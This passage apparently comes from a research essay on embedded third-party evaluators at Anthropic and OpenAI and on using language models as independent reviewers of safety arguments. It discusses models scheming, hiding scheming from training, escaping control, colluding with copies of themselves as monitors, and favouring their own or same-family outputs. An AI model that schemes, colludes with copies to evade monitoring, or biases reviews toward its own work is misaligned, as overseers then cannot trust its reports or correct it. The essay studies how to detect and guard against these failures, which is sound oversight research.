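| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk is low | The models may have crossed a warning threshold, and the report understated acceleration | Redaction, which METR may disclose |

METR's criticisms did not become milder as it spent more time with Anthropic, which counts against the idea that every round of contact makes a reviewer more lenient. But METR's access and publication rights also improved, so it may have become slightly more lenient while learning much more. The reviews also covered different subjects, and the models became more capable. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all four reviews, but this is weak evidence of leniency, because a strict reviewer would also have accepted those conclusions if they were true.

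Comparing developers that METR has and has not worked with would help show whether collaboration affects how strictly METR judges them. METR lists twelve model evaluations done in partnership with developers and three done without any company involvement. However, those three all covered Chinese models with openly available weights, mostly DeepSeek's, so any difference in strictness could have many causes.

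Greater access also made METR's reasoning harder to check. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the November review. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers make faster progress. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A biased reading would matter most for this evidence, and readers can't examine it to form their own interpretation.

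### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company can no longer veto publication. The end of the veto removes one of the clearest reasons for METR to be cautious, although daily contact with Anthropic's staff may strengthen other reasons.

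Anthropic's conditions for evaluators' independence include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who helped choose the tests in an assurance plan could meet these conditions and then judge that plan, so a rule about authorship would have to be separate.

Such a rule would be useful, because embedded evaluators will have many chances to influence what they assess. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it expects these evaluators to follow decisions about how it builds its models and to identify blind spots. An evaluator who points out a blind spot and then watches the company design a test to cover it is no longer a fresh reviewer of that test. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, but Anthropic acknowledges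 that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. The company's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such periods address commitment only if they work like the auditors' rule, not if they merely delay when an assessor can join the company.

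The first assignments suggest that earlier joint work does not disqualify an organisation. Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the project builds on earlier work in which the two organisations stress-tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. That work should help Apollo know where to look. But if those methods turned out to be making models better at hiding their scheming, Apollo would also have to explain why its earlier tests had missed the problem.

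Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside AI models, has a more mixed role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, and that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Under the auditors' rules, someone who had helped debug a training run would be a poor choice to certify it.

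METR has two planned assignments at OpenAI and will have considerable control over the plan for each. In one, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within an agreed scope. In the other, which was still a preliminary agreement in November, it will test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. METR has published proposals for how to assess monitoring, training and the speed of AI research. If OpenAI adopts one of them, METR will write the plan, carry it out and announce the result, much like the lead partner in an audit.

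METR had already worked this way in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report is METR's own assessment of the risk that AI agents inside four companies might escape control, not a review of a developer's argument. This approach removes the developer's favourable framing but leaves METR's framing unreviewed unless someone else checks it. METR also has at least as much reason to defend the developer's plan in such a case as a co-author would, although nobody would call it one.

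Of the four assessors, Transluce has the assignment most like a fresh review, because it will judge tests that OpenAI designed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to assess the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they detect deception. The four assessors could easily arrange to review each other's plans in a similar way, since they will all be working at the same company. For example, Transluce could review METR's plan before METR starts testing, and METR could do the same for Apollo. None of them would be reviewing its own plan, though some ties would remain because they belong to the same small field.

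Most of the public criticism has been about access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Their criticism is reasonable, since an assessor who can't see the evidence will miss flaws however independent it is. Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which directly limits what a candid employee can contribute. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

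### Language models as fresh reviewers

A language model could do some reviews for which no independent person is available. It can read a 100-page argument in minutes, and it has no friendships or job prospects at the developer. If it helped write a plan, the developer can open a new conversation in which the model has no record of having done so, which isn't possible with a human reviewer.

However, a new conversation removes only the model's memory of writing the plan. The model still has the same training, so it will probably find the same arguments persuasive and overlook the same hazards. A second copy of the model would nearly always have chosen the same plan, so if the preference explanation for escalation is right, it should be almost as lenient as the first.

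Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested language models on a two-stage investment task like Staw's. In 4,000 trials where a model either made the investment itself or advised someone else, it showed very little escalation. Models that deliberated with one another escalated more often, in 99.2% of trials for groups of equals and 46.2% for groups with a hierarchy. In another 2,000 trials, a model under combined organisational and personal pressures gave an average of 69% of the money to the failing division, slightly more than Staw's students had.

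Those models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The contrast between conditions is still useful because a developer could recreate the bad conditions by accident. For example, its instructions might tell the model that the team has worked on the plan for months and must release the system on Friday. Asking several models to discuss a plan until they agree might also be worse than asking one.

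METR recommends using several different language models for important reviews, such as checking whether training tasks reward a model for seeking power. Ideally, people would then verify the models' judgements. METR recommends this because a single model may miss something important and because models might collude. This advice is compatible with the investment experiment if each model works alone and a person compares their answers.

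A model may have to review a plan for testing a copy of itself, which creates a risk of collusion that human reviewers don't pose in quite the same form. Anthropic ran a few small tests of whether Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, although it relied largely on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade the results. METR was not very reassured, because it expects models can recognise such scenarios as artificial.

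Models may also overrate text that they wrote themselves. This is hard to establish, because a model that prefers its own answers could be giving better answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But models also favoured their own answers when those were worse, and when the stronger models made a mistake, they were more biased towards it than weaker models were. Having a model reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

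*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human experts' ratings to control for answer quality and found that some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still gave their own answers higher scores. They also favoured answers by other models from the same family. If a developer drafts a safety argument with one of its models, a newer model from the same developer may therefore not be independent enough to review it.

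Neither study tested safety arguments, which are longer than these answers and have no answer key. But language models allow an experiment that would be very expensive with people. A researcher could write 100 plans with a model's help and then plant a serious flaw in each. One copy of the model would review each plan with the writing conversation still in view, a second copy would review it in a new conversation, and a rival company's model would review it too. If the first copy found 60 of the flaws and the other two reviewers each found 80, opening a new conversation would be enough. If both copies found 60 and the rival model found 80, the developer would need a different model.
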